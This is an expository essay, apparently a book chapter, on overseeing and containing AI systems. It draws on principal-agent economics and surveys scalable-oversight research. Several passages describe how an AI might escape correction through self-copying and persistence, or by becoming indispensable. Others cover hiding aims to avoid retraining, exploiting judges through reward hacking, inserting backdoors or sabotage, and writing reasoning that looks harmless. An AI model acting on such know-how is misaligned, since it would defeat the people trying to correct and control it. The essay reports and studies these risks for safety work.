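Escaping correction would take much less advantage than either of the other two. A system would need somewhere to run, a way to pay for or steal computing time, and operators who failed to notice or did not act in time. Sotala points out that a system that turned against its developers might only want more freedom to act, or protection from other, more powerful AIs, so the advantage that would make rebellion worthwhile could vary a lot between systems. The advantage needed to succeed would also depend on how much access the operator gave the system and how closely anyone watched it, so there is no single level of capability at which AI systems in general escape.

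An AI system that people have relied on for long enough may escape correction without leaving its operators' computers, and without any special ability to deceive or fight. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage, including people gradually handing over control because it is profitable. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance supply and demand for ten years, and by then nobody on its staff can do the job by hand. The managers can still switch the system off, but doing so would black out several cities, so they may keep it running even if it starts to behave badly.

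An escaped AI might also survive as rats do, without taking power but despite people's efforts to get rid of it. In 2008 a computer worm called Conficker spread to millions of machines, although Microsoft had already published a fix. Years later it was still on many computers whose owners had never installed the fix. A large AI model would be harder to hide than a small worm because it needs far more storage and specialised chips. But it could change its methods when people started hunting for it.

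As long as such a system stayed small, people would keep most of the computers, money and weapons, and most AI systems might still be working for them. People could lose that lead if the system found allies or enough hardware to keep doubling. At the assumed rate of one doubling a month, a hundred copies would become more than 100,000 in ten months, so much would depend on how quickly people found them.

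## How people oversee agents who know more than they do

How easily an AI system could escape depends partly on how well people watch it. People have long overseen experts who understand the work better than they do. Patients rely on surgeons, governments on generals and shareholders on accountants. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to do what the principal wants.

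### A patient and a surgeon

Suppose a woman with a painful knee asks a surgeon whether she needs an operation. He knows exercise would probably help her just as much, but she can't tell whether his advice is sound. Economists call this hidden knowledge. If she agrees to the operation, she will be unconscious and won't see whether he rushes, a problem called hidden action. Their aims also differ, because the hospital pays him for each operation and she wants as little surgery as possible.

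A surgeon who knows more than his patient may be able to gain at her expense, and economists call this gain an agency rent. If he wanted exactly what she wanted, his extra knowledge would only help her, although he could still make mistakes. If she could see and judge everything he did, she could refuse to pay for needless surgery.

The threat of punishment can partly make up for what she can't see. Let G be what the surgeon gains from misconduct, p the probability that someone detects it, and F the penalty if they do. A surgeon who cares only about his average gain will behave if

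p × F ≥ G

If a needless operation earns a surgeon 100 and the penalty is 500, the chance of detection has to be at least 20 percent to deter him. If a more skilled surgeon writes notes so convincing that the chance falls to 15 percent, the penalty has to rise to about 667. At 1 percent, it would have to be 10,000, which may be more than he owns.

The formula assumes that a surgeon who is caught keeps the 100 and is always punished. If the medical board punishes only half of the surgeons it catches, the expected penalty halves, so with the original numbers detection has to reach 40 percent.

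Other people do most of this detecting and punishing for the patient. Another surgeon can give a second opinion, the hospital counts complications, the board can take away a licence, and medical schools teach students not to operate needlessly. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can be fairly safe as long as some people who understand it are independent of her surgeon.

### Why armies usually obey

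Unlike a surgeon, who can't overthrow the medical board, an army can often overthrow the government that commands it. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) treats civilian leaders as principals and soldiers as their agents. In Feaver's theory, soldiers do not obey automatically but, much like surgeons, consider whether their overseers will catch and punish misconduct.

The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains how Feaver applies this to the Cold War. American officers and civilian leaders wanted quite different things, but the officers mostly did as they were told, because civilians could monitor them easily and the officers expected punishment if they disobeyed. President Truman had encouraged that expectation in 1951 by dismissing Douglas MacArthur, a popular general, even though Truman was unpopular. Civilians do not always punish, though. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*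 (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares MacArthur with General Colin Powell, who kept his job after scuttling President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

Neither general tried to take over the country. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) study attempts to do that. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the country's leader, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of them, about half, succeeded. Attempts were most common in the mid-1960s and then became rarer, but 12 of the 18 from 2003 onwards succeeded.

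*Coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of the data, counts 491 coup attempts up to 2023, of which 245 succeeded. If the earlier counts had not changed, that would mean 34 attempts in 13 years, or about 2.6 a year, down from 7.5. The decline has not been steady. Index on Censorship reports 13 attempts in Africa alone between 2021 and 2023, eight of them successful. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to the data, so the totals will change.

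Since 1950, coups were attempted in at most about 4 percent of more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year). This figure makes civilian control look better than it is, because an army can get its way without a coup. In 1959 Argentine officers forced the president's cabinet to resign, which Powell and Thyne do not count because the president stayed in office. A government that gives its generals everything they ask for may also never face a coup.

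*Coups and regimes* attributes the rarity of coups to deterrence. Plotters act if p × B > (1 − p) × C, where p is now their chance of success, B is what they gain if they succeed and C is what they lose if they fail. If B and C are about equal, they need a better than even chance, and the study takes the actual success rate of 49.9 percent as some support for this. The support is weak, because if all plotters had waited for better than even odds and judged them correctly, clearly more than half of the attempts should have succeeded. But plotters do choose their moment, as the study says, so the success rate of actual coups doesn't show how often armies in general would succeed if they tried.

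Coup plotters can fear failure even when their side has all the tanks, partly because an army consists of many units whose commanders do not know what the others will do. In December 2025 a group of soldiers in Benin captured the national television station and took the two most senior army officers hostage. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, once Nigeria and other neighbours intervened, any officers who were still undecided concluded that the government would win. allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem* reports that coups succeed 85 percent of the time when nobody threatens force, usually because the security forces have stayed united under a senior command, but less than 40 percent of the time when the fighting kills more than 1,000 people.

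Rivalry among soldiers also helps explain why military governments are so unstable. In *Coups and regimes*, military governments account for 5.6 percent of country-years but over 22 percent of coups, while governments run by a dominant party account for 22.6 percent of country-years and 16.7 percent of coups. Bolivia had 23 coup attempts between 1950 and 1984, while Mexico, under one party, had none between 1950 and 2000. A lack of know-how among Mexican officers can hardly explain the difference.

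A third explanation is that most officers believe they ought to obey. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of the armed services to Feaver's theory for this reason. Feaver (2025) also gives norms more weight in *Right or Wrong*, which revisits his early work. He writes that the main norm is that civilians "have the right to be wrong". Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, say that senior officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. This fits poorly with a picture of generals who constantly estimate their chances of punishment, and they may obey mostly because disobedience does not occur to them.

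It is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes, because stable democracies tend to have credible punishment, divided forces and strong norms at once. The threat from abroad may matter too. *Agency Theory*, an overview of the field, describes Michael Desch's thesis that civilian control is weakest when that threat is lowest.

### Two overseers who failed

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, relies on some of Boeing's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, though Boeing pays them. Boeing gave its 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

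A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to assess it independently. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not learn of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of such employees who answered said they felt undue pressure.

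The FAA lacked access to what Boeing knew, and the people who had that access were not independent. Incompetence was less often the problem. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who worried that the MAX's rudder cables were not protected well enough.

The overseers of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, had even less excuse. Enron had used partnerships run by its own finance chief to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in 2002 that Enron's board had failed to ensure the auditor's independence. Andersen was competent enough to see the problem. One of its accounting specialists, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen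 took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. However, Andersen said that Enron had withheld important information about one partnership.

The scandal destroyed Andersen, which had about 85,000 employees. A firm can hardly suffer a greater penalty, but the threat did not deter the partners who handled Enron. They gained from keeping the client, while most of the loss would fall on colleagues who had never worked on the account. The deterrence condition has to hold for the person who makes the decision, so a penalty for the whole organisation may not be enough.

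In both cases, outsiders without Boeing's engineering knowledge or Andersen's years inside Enron could work out what had gone wrong, though they began investigating only after the crashes and the bankruptcy. They had the documents, could question people under oath, and did not depend on the company for their pay.

### Whether cleverer agents do more harm

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used the research on principals and agents to argue against one account of how people might lose control of AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a gradual failure in which people give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of complaints to the police. The systems become very good at reaching these goals at the expense of what people actually want. Some also begin to seek influence, and eventually people can no longer take it back.

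Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* that the research gives no reason to expect anything so terrible. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, but cleverness is not one of them. Agents are harder to manage, for example, when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results are a poor guide to effort, when they are unusual and so hard to replace, or when they can easily coordinate. Economists' models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the agents in them gain only modest rents. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs ministers to manage the kingdom, and suspects that the child would do better with cleverer ones.

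Stuart Armstrong answered in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that advisers have deposed many child rulers. This list doesn't tell us much about how much cleverness matters, because we would need to know whether children lost their thrones more often than adults, or more often to abler ministers. Armstrong is more convincing when he explains that economists study agents who work under strong institutions that punish the worst behaviour. A minister who controls the palace guard has nobody to fear, so his penalty in the deterrence condition is close to zero.

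Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, searched the literature and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. So although Hanson's agents may be infinitely clever, the principals in these models are usually just as clever. Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce any contract. A patient in such a model knows every way her surgeon could cheat and only has to find out whether he did. The fear about AI is largely that a system will do something its overseers never thought of, which these models exclude.

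In the discussion below their essay, Hanson objects that anyone can dismiss any economic theory by pointing out that its assumptions are unproven. He adds that agents often surprise their principals in ordinary life, so economists would have had strong reason to model surprise if it caused a large share of real agency problems. His reply is fair for surgeons and managers but weaker for AI, because economists had little reason to study a gap in ability that no employer had ever faced.

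Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not need unusually high rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for a long time and save them until they had more influence over the future than people have. The models can't rule this out because they measure how much an agent gains, not what it does with the gains. But Carlier and Davidson note that owners can copy an AI far more easily than train another worker, so competition among AI agents may keep their rents low.

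The research therefore gives little support to either Hanson's confidence that the problem stays bounded or the expectation that rents will grow enormously. His list of what makes agents difficult is more useful, because we can check whether each item applies to a particular AI system.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

The human cases suggest that an overseer can keep control of an agent who knows more than she does when rival experts are available, she can replace the agent, penalties are credible, she can see the outcome, and the agent shares her norms. AI systems differ from people on all five conditions, sometimes in ways that help the overseer.

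A rival expert is most useful if he is unlikely to make the same mistake. If two surgeons each fail to spot 20 percent of needless operations, and their errors are independent, only 4 percent will get past both. Two copies of the same AI model may miss exactly the same 20 percent. An overseer can question a hundred copies separately and compare their answers, which gives them no chance to agree on a story. But if they all have the same wrong aim, they may tell the same lie without agreeing on it. A copy can also make a good guess about what the other copies will do, whereas the officers in Benin did not know which side the other units would take. A bank that wants independent checks should therefore use models that different developers have trained in different ways, though experiments with AI overseers are needed to show how much a weaker model can catch.

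Replacing an AI system can be very easy. Truman risked a political crisis when he dismissed MacArthur, but a company can simply return to last month's version of a model. The replacement helps only if it is different, since a new copy of the same model will have the same faults. The company must also have kept an alternative. The FAA could punish Boeing but could not realistically replace it, because the United States has no other maker of large airliners. A company would also struggle to replace its AI system if its staff could no longer do the work without it.

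Of the tools people use to oversee experts, penalties carry over least well to AI systems. A surgeon fears losing his licence, but nobody knows whether any punishment matters to an AI system. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but this may correct the fault without deterring other misconduct. If the model tries to preserve its present aims, the prospect of retraining gives it a reason to hide them. The severity of the penalty is also limited, since people can do little worse than delete the system. If the largest possible penalty were 500 and the system could keep 1,000 from misconduct, it would still gain more than it lost even if detection were certain. After a successful takeover, nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

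People can still punish the companies that build and use AI systems. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based* (2025) explains that a firm can be liable under American law for failing to monitor its agents reasonably, and that product makers can be liable for a defect however careful they were. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) also draws on agency law to address AI agents. Such penalties give a company a reason to check its systems, but that may not be enough, since Andersen's partners also had a reason to check their firm's work and failed to do so adequately.

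Detection can be much easier with AI than with people. A hospital that catches one surgeon cheating learns little about the others, but a developer that catches one copy of a model has reason to suspect every copy. If overseers have an independent 15 percent chance of catching each attempt, they have about an 80 percent chance of catching at least one of ten attempts by different copies. Developers can also record every command, replay the same situation with small changes, and offer a model the same temptation thousands of times. Such tests work less well if the model recognises them. These methods also give little protection against a system that waits for one large opportunity, since overseers would have only one 15 percent chance of catching it.

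Overseers can rely on results only if they appear soon enough for people to reverse the decision. How soon they appear depends on the kind of work, whether a person or an AI system does it. People could see that a 737 MAX had crashed without understanding MCAS, its flight-control software, and regulators could then ground the rest of the fleet. Enron, by contrast, reported good profits for years while hiding its losses. If users can run a program that an AI system wrote, they can see it fail, but the faults in a pension policy it recommends could stay hidden for years.

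Shared norms fill the gaps in every contract. A surgeon's contract probably doesn't forbid leaving mid-operation to take a phone call, because everybody knows that a surgeon shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that economists' work on incomplete contracts can help with AI alignment, since developers can't write down everything they want either. Language models learn many human norms from text, and developers can teach them others and test the models on more cases than any military academy could give a cadet. Researchers can also look inside a model to some extent, which nobody can do with a general's mind.

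But an agent can know a norm and not follow it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points to evidence that AI agents sometimes secretly pursue their own goals and deceive people or other agents, and treats this as an ordinary case of hidden information and differing aims. A norm is valuable to an overseer because the agent follows it even when nobody could catch a violation. If a model follows the norm only when it expects someone to check, the norm gives the overseer no protection beyond what the chance of detection already provides.

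## Supervising a stronger AI system with weaker checkers

An overseer who could not have produced a piece of work may still be able to check it. A child who could never solve a very hard Sudoku can check an AI system's solution by making sure that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged. These checks work however clever the system is and whatever its aims are. Researchers in scalable oversight try to make harder work checkable too, so that people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

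### Why checking can be easier than finding

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a simple program can check every step. The program has no mathematical insight. But if it accepts the proof, the theorem is true, provided that the program works and the mathematicians stated the theorem they meant to prove.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) builds on a similar idea from computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" convinces a much weaker "verifier" that the result of a hard computation is correct. It adds rewinding, which is impossible with a human expert. The verifier controls the AI model, so it can return the model to an earlier state and ask a different question, and the model will not remember the earlier one.

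How easy it is to check an answer also depends on what the system claims about it. The company with 60 possible warehouses can check a claim that a plan costs less than £2 million a year by adding up the costs, but it may have no quick way to check a claim that no cheaper plan exists.

Some answers are about as hard to check as to find. A government that asks an AI system whether to raise the retirement age can't wait thirty years to see whether the advice was good, so its officials have to judge the argument, and a bad argument can be convincing. Large programs are also hard to check. Testers can run a program on thousands of cases and still miss a flaw that appears only in one rare combination of circumstances, so a review that finds no flaws is weak evidence that the program has none.

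*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that people can't judge every change to software written by a superior AI system, and should instead review the decisions and contracts that machines check each change against. A contract is a precise statement of what a part of the program must do. People can judge these decisions and contracts, the paper argues, because they are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. This is an opinion rather than a tested result, and the approach works only if the contracts cover everything that matters. For example, a contract that forbids a program to pay an invoice twice does not stop it from paying the wrong supplier.

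### How a debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to judge answers that they can't assess directly. A debate usually runs as follows:

1. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, considers a question.
2. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers.
3. Over several rounds, each system supports its own answer and points out faults in the other's.
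4. The judge reads the arguments and chooses a winner.
5. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner, so the systems learn to argue in ways that win.

The method relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices, system A claims that they add up to £5 million, and the judge has time to check only one. System B disputes the total. A must then state a total for each half of the pile, and the two totals must add up to £5 million. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong too. B picks that half, and A has to split it again. After at most 14 rounds, a single invoice is left, and the judge can see that it doesn't match A's figure. If A's totals were all correct, any invoice B leads the judge to will match.

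*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyzes mathematically how much of a debate the judge must inspect to reach the right decision, and finds that very little can be enough even for complex tasks.

Many questions don't divide as neatly as an invoice. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the guarantees of the best existing protocol cover problems that break into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way, which roughly means that small errors in judging the parts don't overturn the answer to the whole. A long legal argument in which every step depends on the one before may not meet this condition. B also has to know where A's mistake is, because it can't lead the judge to the faulty step if it knows only that A's conclusion is false.

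### Experiments with human and AI judges

In 2022 no AI system was better than people at most things, so researchers studying how to oversee such systems needed a substitute. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then use experts or an answer key to score those answers.

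Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult exam questions, or questions about a story of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to read. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. So people can benefit from a more knowledgeable system without believing everything it tells them. However, the results came from only four people per task, after the team excluded a fifth person who did far better than the others without help. The assistant also had no instructions to mislead the participants.

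In most debate experiments, one of the AI systems has to defend a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two such studies from 2024, which got different results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains when the judge could see everything. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. This is a problem for oversight, because an engineer reviewing a program written by a more capable system may see every line and still not understand what it does.

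Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps even if nothing is hidden. They tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposal. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three pairs, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points. In the other two, it made no difference.

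Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. One critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic that is no better than the judge has little to add.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy made three contributions of up to 100 words. Participants'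 accuracy rose from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent after the debate.

Other participants questioned a single AI system that argued for one answer. Their accuracy did not improve, and was 48.8 percent afterwards. This is worrying because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, people who use AI are often in this position, deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Debate therefore corrected many mistaken beliefs, but the final accuracy was only 57.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. That is too low for work such as reviewing bank payments. AI judges matter because training a model can take far more judgments than people have time to make. Their results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though chance could explain the fall.

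During training, a stronger system can also learn to earn rewards by exploiting its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, using as the judge a weaker model that could solve only about 67 percent of the problems itself. When the judge assessed solutions without help, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, even though the judge was approving more and more of its answers. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. A model trained with the answer key reached 77.3 percent.

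The stability matters more than the two extra points, because on tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. But Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic to get this result. In early runs without a word limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from giving explanations that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions will probably lead systems to exploit the judge.

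### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model receives an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have, for each role. If E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

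p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard wins half the games when it and Houdini have equal ratings, about 9 percent when Houdini is 400 points ahead, and about 1 percent when Houdini is 800 points ahead.

These ratings describe skill at a particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. They propose that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat at first, then rises, then levels off. For example, a toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess, while in a game as easy as noughts and crosses, extra cleverness soon stops helping. They found roughly this pattern when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game.

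If an overseer can reach the flat part at the top, further improvements in the other system's general ability no longer matter. Someone who can check a Sudoku perfectly, for example, has already reached it.

Engels and colleagues then tested language models on four games that resemble oversight:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers, who are the Guards, try to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating them.
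- **Debate.** Two systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge is the Guard.
- **Backdoor Code.** Houdini hides harmful behaviour in a program, and the Guard inspects the program.
- **Wargames.** An AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model decides what happens.

In Debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at misleading judges, which is what an overseer would want. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. More capable attackers produced more backdoors that worked, but these were no harder to spot.

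Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points more generally capable than its first overseer. The estimates allow for intermediate overseers where they would help.

| Game | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, the overseer does hardly better than chance in Debate and fails about nine times out of ten in the other three games. Debate has a much higher success rate, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while a Guard who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. Larger gaps generally make success even less likely.

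These figures are not estimates of the risk from real systems. Engels and colleagues warn that their games are simple, that they told models to deceive instead of training them to, and that acting out an escape is very different from escaping. The backdoors were often obvious to people. On the other hand, the Debate game does not allow for the possibility that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The figures also assume that the trends continue in straight lines. Nobody knows how many Chatbot Arena points would separate a superintelligence from a person, so we can't use the table to predict when human oversight would fail.

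### Chains of overseers

One way to handle a large capability gap is to divide it into smaller ones. In nested oversight, people start with a weak AI system they trust and use it to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, they trust the stronger system and use it to oversee the next. They repeat this until they reach the system they want to supervise, and every step has to succeed.

Suppose each additional point of general ability adds one point of skill at either escaping oversight or preventing escape. The target system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and its rating for escaping oversight is 100 points above the first overseer's rating for preventing escape. If the first overseer supervises the target directly, the overseer's chance of success is 1/(1 + 10^(100/400)), or about 36 percent.

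We can add an intermediate system 200 points more capable than the first overseer. It is 200 points worse than the target at escaping, so the first overseer leads it by 100 points and has a 64 percent chance of controlling it. The intermediate system is 200 points better than the first overseer at preventing escapes, so it leads the target by 100 points and also has a 64 percent chance of success. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41 percent.

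| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 167 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |

Adding the intermediate system helps because each overseer faces a smaller gap. But in this example, even an overseer facing a system of equal general ability leads by only 300 points and succeeds 85 percent of the time. Extra steps can't raise the success rate at each step above 85 percent, and each one adds another chance to fail. A ten-step chain would succeed only about 13 percent of the time.

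Redesigning the task can help much more than adding steps. For example, people could require the system to submit work in a form that is easy to check. If this gave the overseer another 400 points at every step, two-step oversight would succeed about 90 percent of the time.

Even a 90 percent success rate may not be enough if developers have to repeat the process for every new generation of models. Engels and colleagues calculate how the risk builds up if any failure would mean a permanent loss of control. With a 10 percent chance of failure in each round, the chance of avoiding failure falls below half after seven rounds. With a 1 percent chance, this takes 69 rounds.

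An overseer's own skill may also matter more than the size of the gap between it and the system it supervises. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with several different AI judges. How badly a judge was fooled depended more clearly on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones than on how far ahead of the model it was. The models were far weaker than today's best, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the study provides little evidence about overseers much weaker than the systems they supervise. If the result holds more widely, improving overseers will be worthwhile even when those systems improve just as fast.

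The evidence that weaker checkers can supervise a stronger system is therefore best where the capability gap is small and the task favours the checker. The calculation for a chain of overseers also assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that people are right to trust the first overseer.

### When overseers make the same mistakes

Several overseers are safer than one only if they make different mistakes. If three overseers are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right 97.2 percent of the time.

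Panels of AI judges seem to gain much less than that. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reported error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in panels made up of copies of one model, where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical ones. Panels of models from different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

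A bank that buys models from different developers may therefore get some protection, but less than it expects. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared models as checkers of one another's answers. On multiple-choice exam questions, a checker of the same size from another model family found errors as well as a much stronger model did. On questions that required recalling a fact without answer options, the stronger checker did better, presumably because two weak models may both lack the fact.

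In experiments by Carro and colleagues, having several people read the same debate and cast weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. No way of combining AI judges improved their accuracy significantly. Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. On panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, though the pattern reversed on panels with different kinds of judges. So developers who want several opinions should record each judge's answer before the judges see one another's.

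### Adjusting caution after failures

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method for combining weak overseers without knowing how reliable they are. An AI agent proposes several actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing, and the overseers score each one. For each action, the method adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the fallback. It multiplies this total by a caution level, λ, and subtracts the result from the agent's own score for the action. The agent then takes the action with the highest remaining score.

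After each action, the method updates the caution level:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise. α is the rate of harm people are willing to accept, and η sets how quickly the method adjusts. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel the effect of one harmful action, so in the long run at most about one action in 20 is harmful.

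Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in its most thorough solution. The overseers were ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, which reviewed each solution after seeing only four other files from the program. Without the overseers, the method would have chosen a sabotaged solution for 55 percent of the problems and solved 29 percent. With the overseers and a 5 percent target for sabotage, it chose a sabotaged solution 5.0 percent of the time but solved only 14.3 percent of the problems.

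Weak overseers could therefore hold a stronger agent to a chosen rate of sabotage, but doing so lost about half of the agent's useful work. The remaining benefit was small. If the company had always used the least thorough solution, which was never sabotaged, it would have solved 12 percent of the problems. Accepting 5 percent sabotage brought seven more solved problems than this, but also 15 sabotaged solutions, a trade few companies would want.

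The mathematical guarantee also requires someone to find out whether each action was harmful, although Overman and Bayati show it can tolerate some delay and error. A flaw that stays hidden for years would not raise the caution level in time. They add that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if people can't recover from the first failure.

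### Whether to trust the first overseer

In a chain of AI overseers, people need a reason to trust the first one that doesn't depend on another AI system's approval. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety tests, but nobody has verified that these overseers are aligned. If the first overseer has the wrong aim, it may approve a successor with the same aim, and each later approval will look like further evidence of safety. The formula for nested oversight omits this possibility because it assumes that the Guard is trying to win.

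Using an older, weaker model as the first overseer reduces this risk, because people have had longer to test it and it is probably less able to deceive them. But it also widens the gap in capability between the overseer and the newest system. People can also be the first overseers, but they would have to resist persuasion by systems that already out-argue elite debaters in writing.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This can help a weak overseer, who can usually follow a plan in plain words more easily than work it out from thousands of commands. But what a model writes doesn't always match how it reached its answer. In some experiments, models gave a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint in the question. Training can make this mismatch worse if developers reward a model for reasoning that a monitor doesn't flag, because the model may learn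 to write harmless-looking reasoning without behaving any better.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become less monitorable, so a reader can learn less from it about what the model is doing. An overseer that relies on this reasoning can become less effective when a new model arrives, even if the overseer hasn't changed. Developers therefore need to measure monitorability for each new model and keep checks that don't depend on the written reasoning.

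Most of these methods also remain untested in ordinary use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies may be using some without saying so, but outsiders can't yet learn from the methods' failures.

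## Containing a more capable system

When overseers can't tell whether a system's work is sound, they can still limit the harm it can do. Containment can limit what a system can reach (one folder on one computer), what it may do there (read the files but not change them), or how far the effects of an action spread (the bank holds each payment for a day).

### Methods from safety engineering

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that discussions of AI control concentrate on two extremes, either aligning the model and leaving safety decisions to it or having a person approve every action. They expect universal approval to fail in most settings, because the person either approves actions without scrutiny or slows the system so much that a less safe competitor wins. They take other methods from computer security and from safety engineering for complex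 systems.

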